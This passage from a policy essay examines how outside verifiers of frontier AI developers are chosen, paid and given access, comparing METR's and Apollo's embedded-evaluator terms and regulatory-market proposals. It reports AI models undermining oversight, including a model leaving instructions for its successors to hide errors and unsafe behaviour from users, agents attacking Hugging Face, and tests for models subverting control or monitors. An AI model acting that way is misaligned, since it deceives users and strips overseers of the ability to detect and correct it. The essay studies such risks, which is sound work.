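Some remedies for familiarity replace the assessing organisation rather than its staff. Koivula and Tlaie, for example, would make a developer change its assessor after a set period. The Gujarat rules set such a limit at three years, but the audits were still corrupt because each new auditor also needed to please the plant.

Public registers of interests would be cheaper. A useful register would list each evaluator's shares in developers, past employers and close relatives who work at developers, along with the verifier's donors and free credits. It would also need to trace money through pooled funds to the original donor, which is still an open question for METR. METR already promises that if it can't remove a conflict of interest, it will disclose it in the report concerned. But a register only informs people, and few readers have the time to work out whether a donor's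 0.8 per cent stake matters. Most would depend on journalists, rivals and campaigners to interpret it, some of whom have interests that no register covers.

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk may later have to pay for the damage. It could also have more reason than the developer to prevent harm. The Institute compares this to fire insurance, where a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their safety, while a company that insures most of the street benefits when those houses are safer too.

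This works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion covers a developer whose model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is at most $50 million. Preventing that damage for $100 million a year would be well worth it for the public but would lose the insurer money. Insurers also have little reason to look for harms that nobody could prove in court, such as a secret loyalty that has not yet been used.

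Insurers may not want to cover AI risks in any case. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large the losses are. It recommends a federal backstop for catastrophes too big for private insurers, similar to the US scheme for nuclear accidents. The government would then carry the risk that was supposed to make insurers careful. CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, and insurers would probably rely on them for technical assessments. If developers still chose and paid those IVOs, insurers would be relying on verifiers with a financial reason to favour the developers they assess.

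Developers could also insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes, which would give each a reason to monitor the others. Under the proposal, the companies might form mutual insurers, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The members would understand the technology better than any outside insurer. But outsiders would then depend on developers to judge one another, and the members could hinder a new developer by calling it a bad risk.

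### A trait or a result of incentives?

In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms were more honest at some plants than at others in the same year. This suggests that neutrality depends on who pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the work, rather than being a fixed trait. An insurer isn't neutral in the ordinary sense, since it has money at stake, but it can still judge a risk well if it would have to pay the full cost. Neutrality is therefore better understood as a result of incentives when the ties are financial, and in most cases when they involve careers.

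Incentives explain less about a verifier's conclusions when nobody can check them. The Gujarat auditors' readings could be compared with a second instrument measurement that did not depend on anyone's opinion. There is no comparable check on a verifier asked whether a model is hiding its aims, so there would be little basis for awarding a bonus for accuracy, and the verifier's own honesty and expectations matter more. Changing who pays the verifier would not change what it already believes. A regulator with such a question could give the same evidence to two teams that expect opposite answers, and ask each to say in advance what would change its mind.

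## Who controls the work when evaluators are placed inside AI companies?

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still judge only what the developer lets it see. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators work alongside their staff. Each company chose its own evaluators, but the two agreed to quite different terms.

### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to follow. According to Boise State Public Radio, he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

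Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories welcomed the executives' promises and set five conditions they considered necessary for the results to be credible. A consultancy such as Accenture could find the letter's rules on ownership and payment hard to meet.

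On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could fulfil that pledge by commissioning a short outside review, so it is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access.

The evaluators and developers then argued over publication. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. A later Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team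 employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disagreeing about how much access Apollo had.

### Two teams of six

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI are useful to compare because each has six people and studies whether the developer's models could escape its control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives many of the terms of Apollo's placement.

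| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the verifier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| People and duration | Six people; NDTV gives no end date | Six people for four months |
| Systems open to them | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and saved versions of models, within agreed claims, models and periods |
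| Freedom to talk to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Right to publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports containing Apollo's own conclusions |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
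| Saying that something is missing | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

Accounts of METR's terms differ on customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. NDTV says METR cannot see this material, while UA.News says Anthropic can have it removed from a report. The difference matters because METR could use information it had seen in reaching its conclusions, even if that information was removed from the report.

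METR's terms at OpenAI are narrower than its terms at Anthropic. OpenAI says, in an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, that METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers and actions. METR can decide what to investigate within that run, question saved versions of the model, and read records of its behaviour and of what the monitors caught. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again. In a footnote reported by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

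Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, study what happens inside a model as it trains, so that OpenAI can find and fix unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to verification, because Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI improve its system rather than telling outsiders whether a claim is true.

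### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

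SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Reviewing one chapter does not require a laptop that can open most of the company's files, and an evaluator new to a developer may first need to show that it can keep secrets.

Requiring approval to publish is harder to justify, because an evaluator can be given very little confidential information and still be free to say what it thinks of that information. Anthropic could have combined narrow access with the second tier's publication rights, but at the first tier it kept control of both access and publication.

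Anthropic also decides which evaluators get more access and more freedom to publish. It says it will consider giving SecureBio both after the current review. SecureBio therefore has an incentive to satisfy Anthropic, even if neither organisation ever mentions it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria for these decisions in advance and basing them on security and competence, so that a harsh review could not count against the reviewer.

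### Apollo's terms, step by step

Apollo is testing four claims about subversion, which here means a model secretly undermining its developer's attempts to control or correct it or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News reports that OpenAI has already found something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

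Suppose someone at OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend while a model was training. An engineer knows about it, and Apollo wants to report it.

First, the weekend has to fall within the claims, models and periods that OpenAI and Apollo have agreed to examine. If it doesn't, Apollo must ask for wider access.

Apollo can then request the monitor's records. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. But Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept that promise, since Apollo would have to judge the reason for withholding a document without being able to read it.

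Apollo Research can discuss a problem with an OpenAI engineer if she is on the list of authorised employees. If she is not on the list and approaches Apollo herself, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so she cannot raise the problem without her employer knowing. Formal conversations also go on record, and Apollo's team works on OpenAI's computers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

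Even if the engineer tells Apollo everything, Apollo cannot publish what she said until it has either a formal attestation from OpenAI that the information is correct or independent proof, such as a gap in the monitor's log. This rule is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and asking the company for an official answer may correct the error. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's true account out of the report if Apollo can find no other evidence.

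If OpenAI refuses to attest or redacts evidence, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls these its "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

These rights would give OpenAI more reason not to refuse, but if it still refused, readers would not get the missing fact. They could learn from a report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement about its monitoring, but not whether the monitor was off for a weekend or a year, or whether the engineer was wrong. A cautious reader might assume the worst, but most would probably remember the conclusions Apollo could state.

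### The dispute over one training run

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Infobae reported that outside experts told TechCrunch Apollo could not credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

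The training run is directly relevant to Apollo's first claim, because rewards during reinforcement learning could teach a model to hide what it is doing. It cannot show whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because that requires records of what they did when OpenAI's staff used them. Apollo plans to cover internal use in its second report, so OpenAI may only be starting with training. But if OpenAI considers the run the entire scope, Apollo will not have the evidence it needs for the other claims.

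Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell which is right. Von Arx's group, Nightingale, predicts in a memo that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

It also matters who chooses the training run to be examined. Suppose a developer has completed ten runs and a model learned to deceive its users in one of them. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If the developer knows which run it was, it can reduce that chance to zero by offering a different one. OpenAI's choice of its largest run is easy to defend, because that is a sensible place to look for dangers that smaller runs did not produce. But a developer that controls the choice could still make a bad one later.

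Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Apollo probably did hope to influence them. A public complaint is one of the few ways an evaluator can put pressure on a developer that controls the building and the computers. Apollo's right to describe its limits does little good if using that right damages its relationship with the developer.

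### The letter's five conditions

The open letter's first condition is that evaluators be independent and have full editorial control. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it meets the financial part of this condition at both companies. SecureBio does not have full editorial control, because Anthropic must approve what it publishes. It is doubtful whether Goodfire meets the condition at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz thinks its job there looks very much like contract work. Apollo controls its conclusions but not all the evidence that would support them.

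The second condition is that developers use several organisations with different expertise and cover a range of important risks. OpenAI meets the first half with four assessors, but its first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Anthropic meets the second half, as its evaluators cover a wider range of subjects, including biological weapons. It is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. But only METR has deep access to Anthropic, so no other organisation could check METR's conclusions with similar access.

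Transparency is the third condition, and both agreements do fairly well on it. METR can question redactions, and Apollo can describe what it was unable to examine. The letter accepts redactions that protect intellectual property, privacy or security, but proposes a time limit on the process. It also calls for prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board. This could matter a great deal if an evaluator found that the chief executive had ignored a warning, because the board is usually the only body inside a company that can overrule the chief executive. NDTV's account of METR's terms does not mention a right to such communication.

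Under the fourth condition, developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they report such findings. Donations give METR some of this security. Apollo charges its clients, so losing a developer's business could hurt it more. The condition does not mention the developer's own employees, who may have more to lose by talking to evaluators.

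The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, with exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also want candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Anthropic comes close, but it excludes model architecture, which the letter's exceptions do not cover. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo clearly fails this condition because it limits both the material and the staff Apollo can reach.

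### What is employee-like access?

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly compare it with Altman's promise. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily admitted capable evaluators, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Transluce itself has said that its assessment is not comparable to employee-level access.

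Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI's other defence, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, is only partly convincing. OpenAI is right that the field has no settled standard, and the open letter's signatories agreed that much more work was needed. But OpenAI did not need a standard to know whether its own employees can use Slack, and the letter had set out minimum conditions two months earlier, with AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms.

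"Employee-like" is also a vague promise, because employees of the same company can have very different access. Apollo can question unreleased models, which a new salesperson at OpenAI probably cannot do. The open letter avoids this problem by comparing evaluators to the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, and Anthropic likewise compares them to its risk assessment teams. OpenAI could have defined the term narrowly and still kept its word, but most people who heard Altman's promise would have expected evaluators to be able to talk freely to the people around them.

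### The three dismissals

The three employees OpenAI dismissed, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on AI safety. They lost their jobs around the start of October, after Altman's pledge and before OpenAI's agreements with its assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

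Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. This concern is close to Apollo's fourth claim.

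Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied having done so. Wang did not link her own dismissal to outside evaluators in the same way, but she warned that other employees who worked closely with such groups could be dismissed next.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the employees' public letter. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies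 that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

The public evidence does not show who is right. The former employees have an obvious interest in their version, and OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private. But OpenAI has asked people to believe there was a serious breach without describing it, and outside verification is supposed to make such unsupported claims unnecessary.

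In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. But OpenAI signed METR as an assessor the following month, although METR had to accept a narrower scope than it wanted.

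Apollo's list of authorised employees may offer some protection against another dispute like this one. An employee on the list has written permission to talk to the evaluators, and a record of formal conversations could help her if OpenAI later accused her of saying too much. Employees not on the list lack this protection, so the dismissals are more likely to keep them quiet.

### Bargaining with a company that can say no

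Three of OpenAI's assessors, or their leaders, had publicly asked for more than they received. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for "employee-equivalent access". It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted access limited to agreed claims, models and periods. METR's October proposals for assessing unreleased models had asked for private interviews with staff and, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, had signed the open letter in a personal capacity.

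The gap between the access Apollo asked for and the access it accepted partly reflects each side's alternatives. If talks had failed, OpenAI would have faced criticism but could have approached another evaluator, while Apollo would have had no other way to examine OpenAI's unreleased models. An evaluator in that position will usually accept partial access, because it can learn things from even one training run that it couldn't learn from outside the company. People also often settle for less than they first ask for, and OpenAI may widen the access after its pilot.

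Most of the power therefore stays with a developer that chooses its evaluator, sets the limits of the investigation and can end or decline to renew the arrangement. The open letter's five conditions cover who owns and pays an evaluator, but they do not say that anyone other than the developer should select it. A developer could meet all five and still choose the qualified evaluator it expected to be the least troublesome.

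Changes to the rules on publication are the strongest evidence that some power has moved to evaluators. In June, METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings, and in November OpenAI agreed not to seek redactions simply because a finding was unfavourable. METR has since published a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic, although the company redacted much of the evidence for it.

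The right to publish is most valuable when the evaluator also has broad access. METR could in principle find a problem at Anthropic that nobody had asked it to look for, and report it. At OpenAI, Apollo would first have to find the problem within the agreed scope. A developer that controls access therefore loses little by giving up its veto over publication, because it will have less to censor. Giving an evaluator both broad access and the freedom to publish is a much larger concession, and METR's agreement with Anthropic is the only one of these agreements that comes close to it.

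Outside pressure also limits how a developer can use its power. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the outlet covered the new agreements. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI has said publicly that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. If it removed Apollo mid-pilot, courts, legislators and journalists would want to know why.

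Letting the pilot lapse would attract less attention. After four months, OpenAI could thank Apollo, announce a different partner and never say whether the findings influenced its decision. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Amodei has since published a second essay that sets out a five-part plan for AI legislation and steps Anthropic has taken on its own. A law could stop developers from going without an embedded evaluator, but if it let them choose the evaluator, a company could still replace one that had been too critical with one it expected to be easier to work with.

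## Do many competing verifiers spread power or lower standards?

Some researchers propose that the government license several verifiers and let developers choose among them. This is a middle course between letting each developer pick any evaluator and giving one verifier a monopoly. No verifier could dominate the industry, because developers could switch to another, but they could also switch to avoid a strict one.

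### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out this middle course in detail. Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing a verifier. They first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

The government first decides what result it wants, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, Hadfield and Clark's name for verifiers that can also set detailed requirements and fine companies that break them. Every developer must hire one, but can choose which and switch later. The government checks whether each private regulator's customers achieve the required result. If they don't, it can suspend,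 restrict or revoke that regulator's licence.

Governments usually regulate by specifying methods as well as results. A Chinese standard for generative AI tells developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Developers know exactly what they must do, but they can train a model to pass that particular test. In a regulatory market, the government would decide how rarely models may give harmful help, and private regulators would compete to find better ways of testing for it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers could develop such methods quickly enough. They also don't want to leave the work to developers, because company executives would be settling questions that belong to elected governments.

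Competition is meant to keep any private regulator from becoming too powerful. If one charged too much or made pointless demands, its customers could switch to another. Hadfield and Clark suggest rules that make switching easy, and limits on market share in case one regulator still became dominant. They also think the government's job could become easier, because it might have to watch only five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Private regulators would have a reason to report rivals that won customers by cheating.

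Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because any that failed to achieve the required result would lose its licence. This depends on the government being able to measure the result. It can count road accidents and compare one private regulator's customers with another's. It would learn very little from counting biological attacks, because there might be none for years even if every model on the market would help with one. For this danger, Hadfield and Clark would ask a group of experts whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that models can resist the best available attacks. The experts would judge methods rather than results, so they could miss the same problems as the private regulators they license.

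A regulatory market could also spread power among countries, because each government chooses which regulators to license. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Canada licenses all seven, Japan licenses numbers 1 to 6, and the United Arab Emirates licenses numbers 4 to 7. But a company that wants to sell in all three countries after a single check has to hire number 4, 5 or 6, so those three would probably get most of the international business.

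Frontier AI may have too few developers for such a market. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could hardly support a market of private regulators, because each regulator needs several customers and must be at risk of losing them. If three developers each hired one of five verifiers, at least two verifiers would have no work.

### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a similar system built on IVOs. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set the required outcomes and license competing IVOs to check whether AI systems achieve them. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from companies, including frontier developers.

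The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark would require developers to take part, while Fathom would let them choose. Under Fathom's plan, developers would need a reason to volunteer. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, which describes a workshop Fathom held in Paris in February 2026, suggests protection from lawsuits, insurance cover and an advantage over competitors. The government would have to make these benefits valuable enough to attract developers. But strong legal protection for passing would give developers even more reason to look for an easy verifier.

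Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate organisations, which would keep a verifier from deciding by itself what counts as safe. It also argues that competition would produce "a race to the top on evaluations". For example, most tests use only a few prompts, but some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges with a user. An IVO that learned to find these failures could offer tests that its rivals could not.

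Competition would probably stop a verifier from overcharging developers or imposing its own political views on them. It would improve the tests only if customers wanted better ones. A company selling AI to hospitals might pay for a demanding test because hospitals would trust the result, but a developer rushing to release a model before a competitor might prefer a quick one. Fathom reports that demand for independent checks is still weak and that investors are hesitant, so there is not yet a large market.

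### The most lenient verifier

The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks developers would choose the quickest and most lenient IVO. An IVO that did more than the government's minimum would take longer and cost more, so its customers would leave for one that didn't. Scholl makes this argument in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a response to an article by Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman. Scholl also notes that Fathom's IVOs, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could not fine a developer. Their only serious penalty would be to stop certifying the developer, and they would then lose its fees.

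The developer's customers may not push for stricter checks either. Scholl points out that people who buy a building usually want builders to follow strict fire rules, because their building could burn down. Someone who buys an AI system may suffer little of the harm it causes. If a model helps a stranger plan an attack, the victims probably had no say in which IVO checked it.

The usual answer is that lenient IVOs would lose their licences. Whether this deters them depends on how much they earn by being lenient, how much a licence is worth and how likely they are to be caught. Suppose, hypothetically, that leniency brings an IVO an extra $1 million a year for eight years. There is a 20 per cent chance that the government will find out at the end and revoke its licence, which would cost the IVO $10 million. Leniency pays if

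extra income > chance of losing the licence × cost of losing it.

The extra income is $8 million and the expected loss is $2 million, so leniency is profitable. It would stay profitable until the chance of losing the licence reached 80 per cent or, if the chance remained at 20 per cent, until losing the licence cost $40 million.

| Hypothetical case | Average extra income | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
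|---|---|---|---|
| One review after eight years, 20% chance of losing the licence | $8 million | $2 million | Yes |
| One review after eight years, 80% chance | $8 million | $8 million | Breaks even |
| A review every year, 20% chance each time | $4.2 million | $8.3 million | No |
| One review after eight years, 100% chance, but the licence is worth only $4 million | $8 million | $4 million | Yes |

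Yearly reviews make leniency much easier to deter because an IVO that loses its licence early also loses its later income from leniency. With yearly reviews, leniency would stop being profitable once the chance of losing the licence reached 10 per cent a year. A government that checked often could therefore deter leniency without being especially good at catching it.

The last row shows how competition can weaken the threat of losing a licence. If many IVOs enter the market and drive down fees, each licence becomes less valuable. Once a licence is worth less than the extra income from leniency, an IVO has no financial reason to be strict, even if it is certain to lose the licence eventually.

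Scholl compares IVOs with the credit rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the crisis, banks combined loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. According to Scholl, a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to a more compliant one. The agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to packages that were much riskier than that rating implied. An agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost business immediately. The punishment for inflating them came about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

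Hadfield and Clark also treat the rating agencies as a warning, but they blame poor oversight. The law protected the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and the government did not formally supervise them. In a regulatory market, the government is supposed to check results and revoke licences. Both explanations are plausible, and both lead to the same practical test of whether the government can discover bad verification before a disaster reveals it.

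### Evidence from ratings, implants and accounts

Competition between rating agencies seems to have lowered standards even outside the loan packages of 2008. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied ratings of companies and their bonds as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which had long dominated the market. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default and less closely matched to the interest rates investors demanded.

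One explanation is that agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, and competition reduces those profits. This is the same effect as a licence losing its value. The study is good evidence against the idea that adding verifiers automatically raises standards. It covers a change from two large agencies to three in a market where the rated company usually pays for the rating, so it is weaker evidence about competition between verifiers who are not paid by the companies they check.

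The PIP breast-implant scandal shows how little a certifier may see when the manufacturer chooses and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Surgeons had put PIP implants in at least 300,000 women worldwide. EU rules let PIP choose any suitable notified body, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. The EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* records that the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

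PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and there is no good evidence that the certifier was lenient to keep a customer. The case is therefore better evidence of weak methods than of the effects of competition. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A competing certifier that did more would have charged more for work the law did not require. Later EU rules made surprise visits compulsory at least once every five years, so that no certifier could win business by leaving them out.

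Punishment also came slowly. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility, and an appeal court held it liable in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. A manager deciding in 2005 how carefully to check a customer would have had little reason to worry about a judgment so far away.

Competition may not last, either. Eight large firms dominated international auditing in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen left Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In 2008, the US Government Accountability Office reported that these four audited 98 per cent of the roughly 1,500 American public companies with revenue above $1 billion. The market for auditing small companies was much less concentrated. Few firms have expert staff in as many countries as large multinational companies need.

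Once only four firms remain, a government may be afraid to lose another. If four verifiers had 25 customers each and one lost its licence, the other three would each have to take on about eight more. They might not have the staff, and some might have conflicts of interest with the new customers. Scholl says governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for this reason. In 2005, three years after Andersen's collapse, KPMG admitted it had helped wealthy clients evade tax. It paid $456 million under an agreement that spared it a criminal conviction.

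Smaller punishments may not deter a large firm at all. Scholl mentions that accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000. If a government licenses many verifiers, each licence may be worth too little for a verifier to fear losing it, but if it licenses very few, it may not dare to take one away.

### Paying verifiers to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government could pay private regulators to work carefully. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. The government sets the payments but is not a player in the game.

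Each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs one unit of money. In the main example, investing raises its chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60 per cent. The companies see this choice before deciding whether to neglect safety. A company that neglects safety works 1.5 times as fast, so it will usually beat a safe rival to a valuable market, but it has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that would wipe out its gain. If a regulator catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

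A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its private regulator has invested in good testing. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay private regulators. A "bounty" pays a private regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every private regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the private regulator's profits are as follows.

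| What the companies do | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, no testing | Vigilant payment, good testing | Vigilant payment, no testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the testing is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a bounty, the government pays the private regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. If companies behave well whenever the testing is good, the regulator spends one unit on testing and earns nothing back, so it stops investing and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant payment rewards the regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour, even if it never catches anyone. It earns 0.2 for good testing and nothing for neglecting it.

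For companies that respond to good testing, the payment has to satisfy

payment > cost of good testing ÷ (1 − d²),

where d is the chance that a private regulator catches an unsafe company without investing. If d is zero, any payment above one unit is enough. If careless private regulators caught unsafe companies 30 per cent of the time, the payment would have to exceed about 1.1 units, because carelessness would be less likely to cost them their money.

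Bova and colleagues then simulated what happens when private regulators and companies sometimes try something new and tend to copy whoever is doing best. With bounties, almost no private regulators invested in good testing, and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant payments, many private regulators invested in good testing where companies would otherwise have taken risks that were bad for society. Some still became complacent because, as the first row of the table shows, a private regulator makes more money by not testing companies if they are always safe.

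Direct government regulation prevented more unsafe behaviour in the model than private regulators did, assuming both were equally good at detecting it. But it slowed companies even when the danger was small enough for society to benefit from faster progress. Private regulators stopped investing in many of these cases, which Bova and colleagues count as an advantage when the government doesn't know how dangerous a technology is. This advantage shrinks if an AI disaster would mostly hurt people outside the companies. If that harm is large enough, too little regulation is a much greater concern than too much.

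The model leaves out the problem that worries Scholl most, because companies in the game are matched with a private regulator and can't look for a lenient one. But Bova and colleagues expect that, in a real market, companies would pay more to private regulators they thought would judge them favourably. If leniency brought a private regulator an extra unit of income on top of the unit it saved by not testing, the government's payment would have to exceed two units instead of one. The public would have to spend more as the developer's business became more valuable to the regulator.

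Vigilant payments also require the government to do some monitoring of its own, to find what a private regulator missed. If neither notices that a model is hiding its aims, a careless private regulator keeps its payment. Bova and colleagues also did not model secret deals between private regulators and companies. They suspect that a developer would find it harder to corrupt many private regulators than one public agency. That is true if the developer needs all of them to approve its model, but a developer that can choose its private regulator has to corrupt only one.

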